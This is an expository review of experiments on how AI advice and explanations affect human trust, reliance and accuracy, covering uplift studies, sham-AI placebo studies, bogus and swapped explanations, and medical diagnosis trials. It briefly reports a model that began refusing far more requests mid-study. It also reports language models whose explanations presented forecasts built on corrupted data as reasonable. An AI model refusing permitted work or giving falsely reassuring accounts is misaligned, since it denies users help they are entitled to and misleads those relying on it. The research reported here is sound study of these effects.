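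Testing whether the effects of a tool and of belief simply add together takes even more judgments. A balanced placebo trial needs about 2,900 in each of its four groups to detect a combined effect that differs by 5 points from the sum of the two separate effects.

### How to support a claim of no effect

A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that an intervention had no effect. If two groups make 100 judgments each and both score 60%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +14 points.

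An equivalence test checks whether any effect is too small to matter. Before collecting data, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points in either direction. They then run two tests, one to rule out a gain of 5 points or more and one to rule out a loss of 5 points or more. Both tests succeed if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 (90% because each test allows a 5% error). With 100 judgments per group, the interval in the example is about ±11 points, so the researchers can't rule out a difference that matters. With 2,000 it is about ±2.5, so they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter by their own standard. They need to justify that standard, since a 4-point loss might be trivial in a word puzzle but serious in cancer screening.

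Lukassen and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this idea. They treated effects of up to roughly 5 points as practically zero and required a 95% probability that the true effect was that small. In a task where the models estimated the size of forecasting errors, the probability was only 35% when they compared full information, including an explanation, with basic information alone. Adding only the explanation to otherwise full information changed accuracy from 41.7% to 39.2%, but the data were compatible with anything from about 25% to 51%. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explanations do not improve accuracy, but their data show only that they didn't detect an improvement.

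### What practitioners say about uplift studies

Human uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Companies and governments use them to judge whether a model is safe to release. In mid-2025 Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, seven of which looked at whether AI could help someone cause serious harm.

The median study had 110 participants. If half of them had AI and each person either succeeded or failed at one task, a study of that size could reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 60% to about 83%, but not a much smaller one. Missing an effect is especially dangerous in research on misuse, because people may mistake the failure to find one for evidence of safety.

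Practitioners also described models that changed during a study. One noticed that a model had begun refusing far more requests under the same name. If an update affects everyone in the AI group in the same way, the comparison between groups can remain fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If different people use different versions, there is no single treatment to evaluate. Developers could solve this by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version.

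It is also hard to keep a control group from using AI. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. If AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points and 30% of the control group secretly use it to full effect, the measured rise will be only 7 points. Practitioners suggested locking down laptops, blocking websites, and letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they broke the rules. Paying people for good results makes a study more realistic, but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Some people may refuse to work without AI, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had difficulty keeping a control group.

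Even a clear result may not apply outside the study. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals. One practitioner recruited law students because lawyers were too expensive. A study that finds no uplift on one route to causing harm doesn't rule out uplift on others. People also get better at using AI, so a novice who gains nothing today might succeed after six months of practice. When a new model appears, researchers have to recruit new participants to test it.

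The interviews show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Only 16 of the 53 people whom Paskov and colleagues approached took part, and only one of them worked at an AI company.

### Can language models replace human participants?

Simulated participants would let researchers cheaply collect thousands of judgments and repeat a study for every new model. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this idea against an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw a question and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose to rely on the hidden answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, which gives 15 rates of reliance to compare.

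The best language model's reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. On law questions with strong certainty, for example, people relied on the AI 83% of the time, while this model relied on it 33% of the time. A larger model ranked the 15 situations in nearly the same order as people did, but its rate on those law questions was 2%.

The models also did badly at predicting how reliance differed between subjects. The best one had an average error of 8.3 points. Assuming that the subject makes no difference gives an error of 4.6, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5. Telling the models to play different kinds of people didn't solve the problem. It brought one model's overall rates closer to the human ones but made its predicted differences between subjects less accurate.

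These were fairly small, openly available models from 2024, and there was only one human experiment to compare them with. Wang and Hu also had to guess which expressions of certainty had originally accompanied which questions. Today's best models might do better, but researchers would have to check them against human results before relying on them.

More simulated answers wouldn't remove the need for this check. Lukassen and colleagues collected 2,730 judgments, but all came from two models, so the large number gives little information about how people would respond. For now, simulated participants are better suited to finding faults in a task before real people attempt it, a use that one of the practitioners suggested.

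## Placebo experiments: AI that does not exist and explanations that say nothing

The idea that an empty explanation can persuade people comes from an experiment at a copying machine in a university library. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had experimenters approach 120 people who were about to start copying and ask to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more. These are the shares of people who agreed:

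| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small favour** | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| **Large favour** | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but did not help when it was large. Langer and colleagues had predicted this. They thought people follow a learned script for small requests, agreeing if they are given a reason without taking in what it is, and consider the reason itself only when the request would inconvenience them.

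This famous result comes from a small sample. The statistical test for small favours compared both kinds of reason together with no reason. When only the empty reason is compared with no reason, a gap as large as the one observed, 14 out of 15 against 9 out of 15, would occur by chance about 8% of the time. For large favours, the advantage of the real reason also fell short of the usual threshold for significance. One of the two experimenters knew what the study was meant to show, which may have affected how he asked.

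*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further experiments at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people, and neither reproduced the original result. In another of its experiments, people agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. The paper concludes that people do think about the reasons they hear. That may go too far, since noticing a bad reason is different from noticing an empty one, and a study of 42 people could easily miss a real effect. But these results mean we can't just assume the original finding holds and apply it to AI.

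### Sham AI

Participants in a sham-AI experiment get no real help, so if they do better or worse with the "AI", the cause is either chance or their beliefs. Kosch and colleagues ran the two word-puzzle experiments in the table below, Kloft and colleagues the letter task, and von Felten and colleagues the mouse task. Villa and colleagues published the card-game experiment in 2023, and Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* describes it.

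| Task | People in the analysis | Expectations | Behaviour and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles, separate groups | 255 | Higher for one sham AI, not clearly for the other | No detectable change in puzzles solved |
| Word puzzles, same people with and without "AI" | 75 | Higher | No detectable change in puzzles solved |
| Recognising letters | 64 (58 for performance) | Higher, even after a negative description | Slightly faster and more accurate |
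| Card game | 27 | Most thought the "AI" had helped | More risk-taking |
| Pointing with a computer mouse | 28 | Higher | No detectable change in speed or errors |

For their first experiment, Kosch and colleagues recruited 369 people, but excluded many who misunderstood the instructions or barely attempted the task. They told one group that an AI would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told a second group that an AI would use the webcam to judge their stress from their heart rate and facial expressions. They told a third group that they would get no help. Everyone got the same 20 puzzles.

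The supposed error-based AI raised people's expectations, and they still rated their performance higher afterwards. The supposed webcam AI had no clear effect on expectations or ratings. Accuracy was 71.1% with the error-based AI, 67.6% with the webcam AI and 70.6% with no AI, differences that chance could easily explain. Both sham-AI groups agreed more than the control group that the puzzles had adapted to them. The error-based group was the most convinced on average, even though its members could in principle have noticed that a mistake didn't lead to an easier puzzle.

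In the second experiment, each person attempted 40 puzzles with the webcam "AI" and 40 without it. The analysis included 75 of the 100 people recruited. They expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. So the sham AI didn't make people overconfident on average. They underestimated themselves when they thought they had no help, and believing in the AI happened to bring their expectations close to their actual scores.

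Kosch and colleagues planned this experiment to detect a change in accuracy of about 3 percentage points. But people's scores varied more between the two rounds than expected, and the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Kosch and colleagues also calculate that the data are 7.7 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. These results are decent evidence against a large placebo effect, but they don't rule out one as small as the 0.7-point gain in the letter task.

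Expectations may also have mattered for some people. Those whose expectations rose most with the "AI" tended to improve most with it (a correlation of 0.28). Differences in skill can't easily explain this, because each person was compared with themselves. However, people stated their expectations for the second round after finishing the first, so their experience of the task could have influenced both their expectations and their results.

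#### When people expect the AI to hurt

Kloft and colleagues described their sham AI to 33 participants as unreliable and risky, and said it had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users. They told 31 others that it was reliable, improved performance and reduced stress. All participants wore electrodes that supposedly let the AI adjust the pace of the task to their stress.

The description made no detectable difference to expectations. People's estimates of their scores, averaged over those made before and after the task, were about 142 of 200 letters with the AI on and 130 with it off. Both were too low, since people got about 90% of the letters right. As in the word puzzles, the AI made people less pessimistic.

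An online follow-up suggests that some people hadn't taken in the negative description. All 90 participants in the analysis read a negative description, but only 46 had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. These 46 rated their expected speed at 61 on average, and the others at 70, on a scale from 0 (slower with the AI) to 100 (faster), where 50 is neutral. The 46 also no longer expected to get more answers right with the AI, though they still expected to do somewhat better overall. So the warning lowered expectations when people had to understand it, but it didn't make them expect the AI to harm their performance.

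Kloft and colleagues also looked at how the small gain in the letter task came about, using a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as the gradual collection of noisy evidence until there is enough for one answer. The model's estimates suggest that with the "AI" on, people collected evidence faster and required slightly more of it before answering. That would explain why they were both quicker and more accurate, since settling for less evidence would have made them quicker but led to more mistakes.

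This looks like better concentration, though concentration was estimated from response times and errors using a model, not measured directly. Belief in the AI made no difference to the gain in speed, so it also isn't clear that belief was responsible here. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and another 27 had some suspicions. Perhaps people tried a little harder when they were told on screen that the AI was active, because they guessed that the researchers wanted an improvement.

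#### Feeling helped by an ordinary mouse

In one round, von Felten and colleagues made the software appear to connect to a forecasting model that would smooth the cursor's path, and even staged a connection error. In another, participants rested a hand on a fake sensor that supposedly read their heart rate and sweat. Participants then clicked on targets of different sizes and distances, a standard test that combines speed and precision into a single rate, in bits per second. They averaged 5.54 with the ordinary mouse, 5.57 with the "predictive" one and 5.60 with the "biosensor" one, with error rates of 9.0%, 8.2% and 9.0%, respectively.

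In interviews, many participants nevertheless described how the AI had helped. They called the predictive mouse smoother and faster, and one liked not having to make large hand movements. Their ratings on standard questionnaires showed no such benefit. Usability was 83 out of 100 for both the ordinary and predictive mouse, and 73 for the biosensor mouse. These scores differed significantly on one statistical test, but not on another that was better suited to how the ratings were distributed. If the drop is real, participants found the mouse worse when told the most elaborate story about it, possibly because they had to keep one hand on a sensor.

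Interviews alone would have given a very different impression of this mouse. A company that asked customers whether an "AI-assisted" device helped them could collect sincere, detailed praise for a feature that didn't exist.

#### Taking more risks

In the card game, participants gained or lost points by turning over cards with hidden values. Villa and colleagues told them that an AI-controlled brain-computer interface would use sounds to help them keep track of the loss cards. The interface did nothing, and the researchers had rigged the game so that loss cards almost never appeared. According to Aalto University, most participants thought the device had helped, which led them to take greater risks.

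Of the four cases, this one shows most clearly that belief changed what people did, and it is the most worrying for safety. But the rigged game gave people a reason for their belief. If someone says that a device will help you avoid bad cards, and bad cards then hardly ever appear, it is reasonable to conclude that the device works. In real use, people would usually notice sooner that an AI did nothing. The extra risk did the participants little harm, so the experiment shows that their behaviour changed, but not that their results got worse. The size of the change is also uncertain, because only 27 people took part.

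### Empty and invented explanations

A sham AI that gives no advice can't cause over-reliance. To test whether an explanation with no information can make people accept a recommendation, researchers need a system that gives recommendations.

For *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues built a mock dieting app. They asked 30 people with a background in information technology to plan meals with it for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

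Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones, for example that the app needed their mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The other ten saw real explanations, which described how the app used these details to calculate calories and how certain it was of its recommendations. The results were:

| | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
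|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The second row shows that people who had learned nothing about the algorithm felt they understood it at least as well as people who had. The third row suggests that the effect went beyond attitudes. But with ten people per group, a gap as large as 0 against 4 would appear by chance about 9% of the time, and Eiband and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

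The placebo explanation also contained a promise. The text shown with the recommended meals included the claim that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation". The reason given, that the algorithm had calculated it, is empty, but people were still told that the salad would work better than the alternatives. The four people who chose it said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the mere form of an explanation. A stricter placebo would have left the promise out or shown it to all three groups.

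We also cannot say whether the people who chose the salad made a mistake, because the mother was willing to eat it if the alternatives would make too much difference to her weight loss. The study therefore measures trust and reliance, but not the quality of decisions. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-stakes task to match the small favour at the copying machine, and they suggest testing placebic explanations in high-stakes decisions, such as medical ones. If the copying-machine result carries over, empty explanations should have much less effect on those decisions.

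#### Useful words against empty ones

Shymanski, Brue and Sen did measure performance in the chess experiment they report in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. They gave people practice puzzles in which a computer recommended the best move after a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three groups then tried to solve new puzzles without help.

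The groups were about equally satisfied with the computer and did not clearly differ in how well they thought it had explained its moves. But on the new puzzles, people who had read useful explanations scored 0.129 on a measure of how quickly and in how few moves they solved them, compared with 0.102 for people who had read placebic ones. During practice, the placebic group had done at least as well (0.130 against 0.126). Neither a satisfaction survey nor a test taken while the computer was still helping would have shown this difference.

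Two results went against the researchers' expectations. Placebic explanations didn't make people more satisfied than no explanation, which counts against the idea that any explanation pleases users. And the group with useful explanations did not do clearly better on the new puzzles than the group without any (0.110). The analysis left out 163 of the 371 attempts at these puzzles, because people hadn't finished them, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. If the explanations affected who gave up, these exclusions could have distorted the comparison. Still, in contrast to the dieting study, the content of an explanation seems to have mattered here, even though people didn't notice its quality.

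#### Bogus explanations of Eurovision songs

An explanation can also contain plenty of content unrelated to how the system reached its answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, call this a bogus explanation. They asked 80 people to listen to clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries and guess whether each had come first or last. People then saw an AI's supposed predictions and could change their answers. The predictions were designed to be right only half the time, and they often contradicted the person's guess.

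Half the participants also saw an explanation for each prediction. The researchers made each one by picking a random line from the song and having ChatGPT justify the prediction as if that line had decided it. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which the AI couldn't have judged because it supposedly had only the artist, country and lyrics. No participant pointed this out. Many of the 23 participants who commented on the explanations found them plausible, at least individually.

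But the explanations didn't make people follow the AI. When it disagreed with them, people in both groups switched to its answer about 8% of the time. Ten of the 40 people who saw no explanations switched at least once, compared with seven of the 40 who saw them. People who saw explanations were more doubtful that the AI could predict the next winner, yet they reported slightly more trust in it, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.55 for the others.

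None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Before seeing any predictions, the group that would see explanations also happened to take longer over its first guesses and get more of them right (70% against 63%), which may have made it less willing to switch.

The results agree with the dieting study on stated trust but not on behaviour. This may be because the Eurovision participants had already committed themselves to an answer, while the dieting app's users had not. It may also be because a detailed argument gives people something to disagree with. A reader can think it silly to claim that a particular line makes a song a winner, but has nothing to dispute in the statement that an algorithm takes their weight into account. Spillner and colleagues had no group with real explanations, so their experiment can't show whether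 genuine reasons would have done any better. The later section on chatbots covers explanations written to deceive.

### Explanations swapped between cases

Lukassen and colleagues swapped explanations between electricity forecasts. The swapped explanations do not differ from real ones in length and style, as empty and bogus explanations often do. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations from a numerical breakdown of how each input had raised or lowered the forecast. The same two models then served as the readers.

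Their task was to judge whether each of 60 forecasts was off by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30% or by more, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. In every version they saw the inputs, the numerical breakdown and the forecasting system's usual accuracy. Only the written explanation varied:

| | No explanation | Real explanation | Swapped explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgments** | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
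| **Mean confidence (1–5)** | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explanations raise confidence because text is present, regardless of its content, and that they don't improve accuracy, but both conclusions need qualifying.

The accuracy figures could hardly have shown a benefit from the explanations. In 29 of the 60 cases the error was between 5% and 15%, so always giving that answer would have been right 48.3% of the time, more often than the models were in any version. This suggests that the models could extract almost nothing about the size of the error from what they saw. The explanations only put that information into words, so they couldn't have helped if it didn't reveal how wrong a forecast was.

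Real explanations produced a statistically clear increase in confidence (p = .002). The increase with swapped explanations narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = .051), and the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly (p = .12). In the statistical model, the estimated effect of the swapped text was about 60% of that of the real text. The experiment suggests that the mere presence of text caused the whole increase, but it doesn't show this, because the data are also compatible with the content accounting for a good part of it.

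The explanations also included reassurance, because the instructions asked the writers to tell a lay reader how much confidence to place in each forecast. One explanation said the reader could "reasonably trust the prediction", give or take 25 kilowatt-hours, when the forecast was 33 kilowatt-hours too low. Such advice reads just as well beside a different week's forecast, and could raise confidence there too.

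Another experiment in the same paper gives a further reason for caution. It also compared real explanations with none, using the same forecasts, texts and models. Average confidence was 3.92 with explanations and 3.81 without, not a statistically significant increase (p = .62). Accuracy with real explanations was 39.2%, compared with 47.9% in the swap test. That 8.7-point gap between two supposedly identical set-ups is three times the difference in accuracy between real explanations and none in the swap test.

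Two other tests gave equally unclear results on accuracy. In the first, the models predicted whether a forecast would go up, go down or stay about the same after a change in its inputs, and they were right 53.3% of the time without explanations and 57.9% with them. In the second, the models studied five solved examples before judging a new forecast, and their accuracy was 36.4% when the examples had no explanations and 40.5% when they did. Neither difference was statistically significant, though real benefits of this size are possible. The new forecast in the second test came without an explanation, and confidence was 3.57 whether or not the examples had included explanations. This fits the idea that an explanation raises confidence only while the reader is looking at it.

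#### Faithful explanations of bad forecasts

The paper's clearest result comes from the test with corrupted data, in which the models caught 30% of unreliable forecasts without explanations and 15% with them. Lukassen and colleagues had changed the record of past electricity use so that it was far too low for winter weeks and far too high for summer weeks. The forecasting system processed these figures as usual, and new explanations described which of them had influenced the forecast.

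These explanations were faithful to the system's calculation. They failed because the calculation started from false data, and the language models that wrote them presented the forecasts as reasonable without pointing out that the figures made no sense for the time of year. Readers' average confidence was about 3.9 out of 5 with explanations and 3.8 without, although most of their judgments were wrong. On the corrupted data, the models also tended to be wrong more often when they were more confident.

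Lukassen and colleagues didn't try swapped explanations on the corrupted data, so the swap test doesn't establish that any fluent text would have hidden the problem. The false reassurance may have come from the presence of text, from general statements that the system was fairly accurate, or from a specific account that made strange figures look normal. These causes need different remedies. If the specific account was the cause, for instance, a separate check for unusual data might help, and Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing its result before the explanation.

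People might also respond differently from the language models used in their place. Someone who knows that homes use more electricity in winter might notice the strange figures immediately, or might never look at them if given a readable summary.

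## Experiments on explanations of AI predictions, including medical ones

Most experiments on explanations use real ones, which accompany the output of a classifier (a system that sorts cases into categories) or a forecasting system. An explanation may be text, a heatmap, a set of similar past cases, or scores for how much each input raised or lowered the result. The prediction alone may help people, so researchers have to find out what the explanation adds.

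### Adding help one step at a time

In the standard design, people give an answer before seeing the AI's advice, answer again after seeing it, and can then revise their answer once more after seeing an explanation. Any change at this last step is meant to show what the explanation adds.

In a puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, which was either a short text from a language model or a heatmap of the regions that mattered most to the AI's answer. Accuracy rose after participants saw the AI's answer but not after they saw the explanation, while confidence rose only after the explanation.

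Average accuracy stayed flat, and the explanation seems to have made little difference whether the AI was right or wrong. People were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation when the AI was wrong, and their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. But with only 27 participants, the experiment could have missed changes of several percentage points.

A second experiment removed the fixed order by giving separate groups of 20 students different kinds of help with ten hard puzzles. The AI was right on six of them. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four. Students who read the AI's text explanations accepted 84.2% of its right answers and recovered from 16.2% of its wrong ones. Students who saw the probability the AI gave to each option accepted 75.8% and recovered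 from 37.5%. It seems that students found the text persuasive but could use the probabilities to choose an answer, though the differences in recovery narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055).

The results were very different for law-school questions. The AI's text explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, while explanations from human experts raised it only to 55.5%, which was not a significant gain. The AI alone was right 60% of the time, so only the group with its text explanations outperformed it. No group worked without AI, so we don't know how well these students would have done alone.

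### Why agreement and approval are poor evidence

The idea that explanations might mainly persuade people dates back to at least 2020. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the person working with the AI. In that situation, an explanation can improve results just by making people agree with the AI more often.

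Bansal and colleagues therefore tested AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants, on three datasets. People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations didn't increase this gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Researchers had also been using two shortcuts to judge explanations. They asked people to predict the AI's output from its explanation, or asked how much they trusted or liked the system. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared both measures with people's performance on real decisions made with AI help, and found that neither predicted it. This makes sense because someone can learn what an AI will say without learning when it is wrong, and a pleasant explanation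 may require less thought than a useful one.

Ratings do sometimes agree with performance. In the law-school experiment, the AI's text explanations received the highest ratings and produced the highest accuracy. In the second puzzle experiment, people rated the probabilities as clearer than the explanations, but accuracy didn't differ significantly. A researcher with only the ratings couldn't have told these cases apart.

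### What explanations add to medical advice

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, classified only 8 of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. Even some of these eight provide little evidence about clinical decisions. One surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heatmaps as understandable and trustworthy, and another compared types of explanation on 118 non-experts.

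A third study in the review did measure accuracy. It had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with a heatmap added. Three larger trials also measured accuracy with and without explanations. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations of skin-cancer predictions, and Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested an improved version. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave clinicians both ordinary and deliberately biased predictions. These are the accuracy figures:

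| Task and participants | No AI | AI's prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Skin lesions, 116 clinicians (2024) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Skin lesions, 76 dermatologists (2025) | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Respiratory failure, 457 clinicians, ordinary AI | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, same clinicians, biased AI | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |

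Accuracy was slightly higher with explanations in every row, but the improvement was statistically significant only in the 2025 skin-cancer trial. Wherever researchers measured the effect of the prediction itself, it raised or lowered accuracy by more than the explanation did.

#### Trust and accuracy in skin-cancer diagnosis

The system in the 2024 trial looked for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge of a lesion, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. Its explanations named the features it found and outlined them, so they described what had led to the diagnosis. Clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles first without the system, then with its predictions, and then with its explanations as well.

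Explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to +3 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

Clinicians also agreed with the system more often when they saw explanations (79.5% of the time, against 77.1% without them). When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9% with explanations. This increase could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that explanations helped clinicians spot mistakes.

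Clinicians' trust also didn't depend on how certain the system was. With explanations, their average trust rating was 6.95 for predictions marked as certain and 6.96 for those marked as uncertain. Chanda and colleagues present the higher trust as an advance towards clinical use. It may make clinicians more willing to use the system, but it didn't make them more cautious about uncertain predictions.

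In the 2025 trial, dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's predictions. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with both predictions and explanations. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, or slightly less than half an image per person. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why this trial found a clearer benefit than the first. The new system was more accurate and showed only the explanation it was most confident about, while the old one showed all of them. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after each image. These reasons are plausible, but the two results may not conflict, since the first trial's data are also roughly compatible with a gain of nearly 3 points.

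The cause of the gain is uncertain because the explanations always came second and no comparison group diagnosed the images twice without them. Chanda and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors rarely remember individual medical images. But the dermatologists could still have become more familiar with the task or paid more attention the second time.

Some of the gain may also have come from dermatologists following the AI more often, rather than from better detecting its mistakes. In the 753 diagnoses with eye-tracking data, their agreement with the AI rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. The AI was right about 86.5% of the time on its own test images. As a rough estimate, if the dermatologists became equally more likely to accept right and wrong predictions, the 1.9-point rise in agreement would add about 1.4 points to their accuracy.

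#### When the AI is biased

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a systematically biased AI. Clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three ordinary and three biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations with the predictions.

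The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations showed that the AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These explanations should have warned clinicians, but they still did much worse than they had alone.

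The estimated benefit of explanations was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). The explanations may therefore have prevented a fair share of the harm, but even the top of that range is well below the 11.3 points lost. An organisation that relied on these explanations to protect patients from a biased model would have been taking a serious risk.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the trial included only correct advice, so it couldn't have detected this problem.

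### Professionals doing their usual work

Professionals may use explanations differently when the task resembles their own job. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight people who professionally score sleep recordings to find arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that doctors count when diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea. Each participant scored about twelve hours of recordings.

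The participants worked either alone, with an AI that gave no explanations, or with a "transparent" AI that showed its confidence and which signals had influenced it. Some had the AI's help from the start, while in other cases participants scored the recording first and then used the AI to check their work. When they used it as a check, the transparent version improved their median performance at identifying individual arousals by about 30% compared with the version without explanations.

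This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations, but the transparent version showed several kinds of information together, so we can't tell whether the explanations or the confidence scores helped. Kraft and colleagues also measured performance against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. Explanations that led people to copy the AI would therefore tend to improve their measured performance, even where another expert would have scored the recording differently.

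Both the transparent version and the later check also made scoring slower. Seven of the eight participants said they would use the system with few or no changes. Most preferred to have help from the start, which was faster, but a hospital that followed this preference might lose some of the benefit.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit from explanations in a study of 16 hospital staff, mostly ward managers. The AI suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Each participant reviewed one set of suggestions without explanations and one with a short reason for each change, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

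Participants generally spoke well of the explanations. But they accepted an average of 4.44 suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them, and their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.69 without explanations and 5.75 with them. With 16 participants, the study could reliably detect only fairly large changes, of around three quarters of a standard deviation. It also didn't measure whether participants were right to accept a suggestion, so explanations could have made their decisions better or worse without changing how many suggestions they accepted.

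Eye tracking did show that, with explanations, the median share of viewing time participants spent on the AI's advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan. But participants had to look at the plan to find out whether a suggestion really reduced overstaffing. If the explanations made them feel they could skip that step, the explanations may have weakened the oversight they were supposed to support.

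### Do explanations help when people can check them?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a simple account of these mixed results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. For example, a list of the inputs that influenced a house-price estimate shows something about how the AI reached it, but doesn't let a buyer check whether the price is right.

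*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 people tried to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. For example, if the AI marks a route through a difficult maze, following the line to see whether it crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a right answer all affected how often people followed wrong advice.

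Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people decide whether to check an AI's prediction by weighing the effort against the expected benefit. On this view, designers can reduce over-reliance by making mistakes easier to find, rather than having to accept it as an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

#### Where the account fits

The account fits the contrast between the puzzles and the law-school questions. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text of a law-school question. To check a verbal explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate the words back into shapes, which may be almost as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason, but caution that the experiments used different AI models and explanations of different quality, so the type of task may not explain the contrast.

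It also fits the result with biased predictions. A heatmap on an X-ray can show that the AI relied on the wrong area, but the clinician has to notice that the area is irrelevant, conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and then decide without it whether the patient has pneumonia. In the sleep study, by contrast, participants who had already scored a recording could compare the AI's evidence with their own reading of the signals.

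#### Where it runs into trouble

The skin-cancer trials fit this pattern less well. If the system labels and outlines black dots near a lesion's edge, a dermatologist can check that they are there. Yet the benefit was uncertain in 2024 and small in 2025. Perhaps the features were easy to confirm but didn't settle the diagnosis, since a harmless mole can have some of them too.

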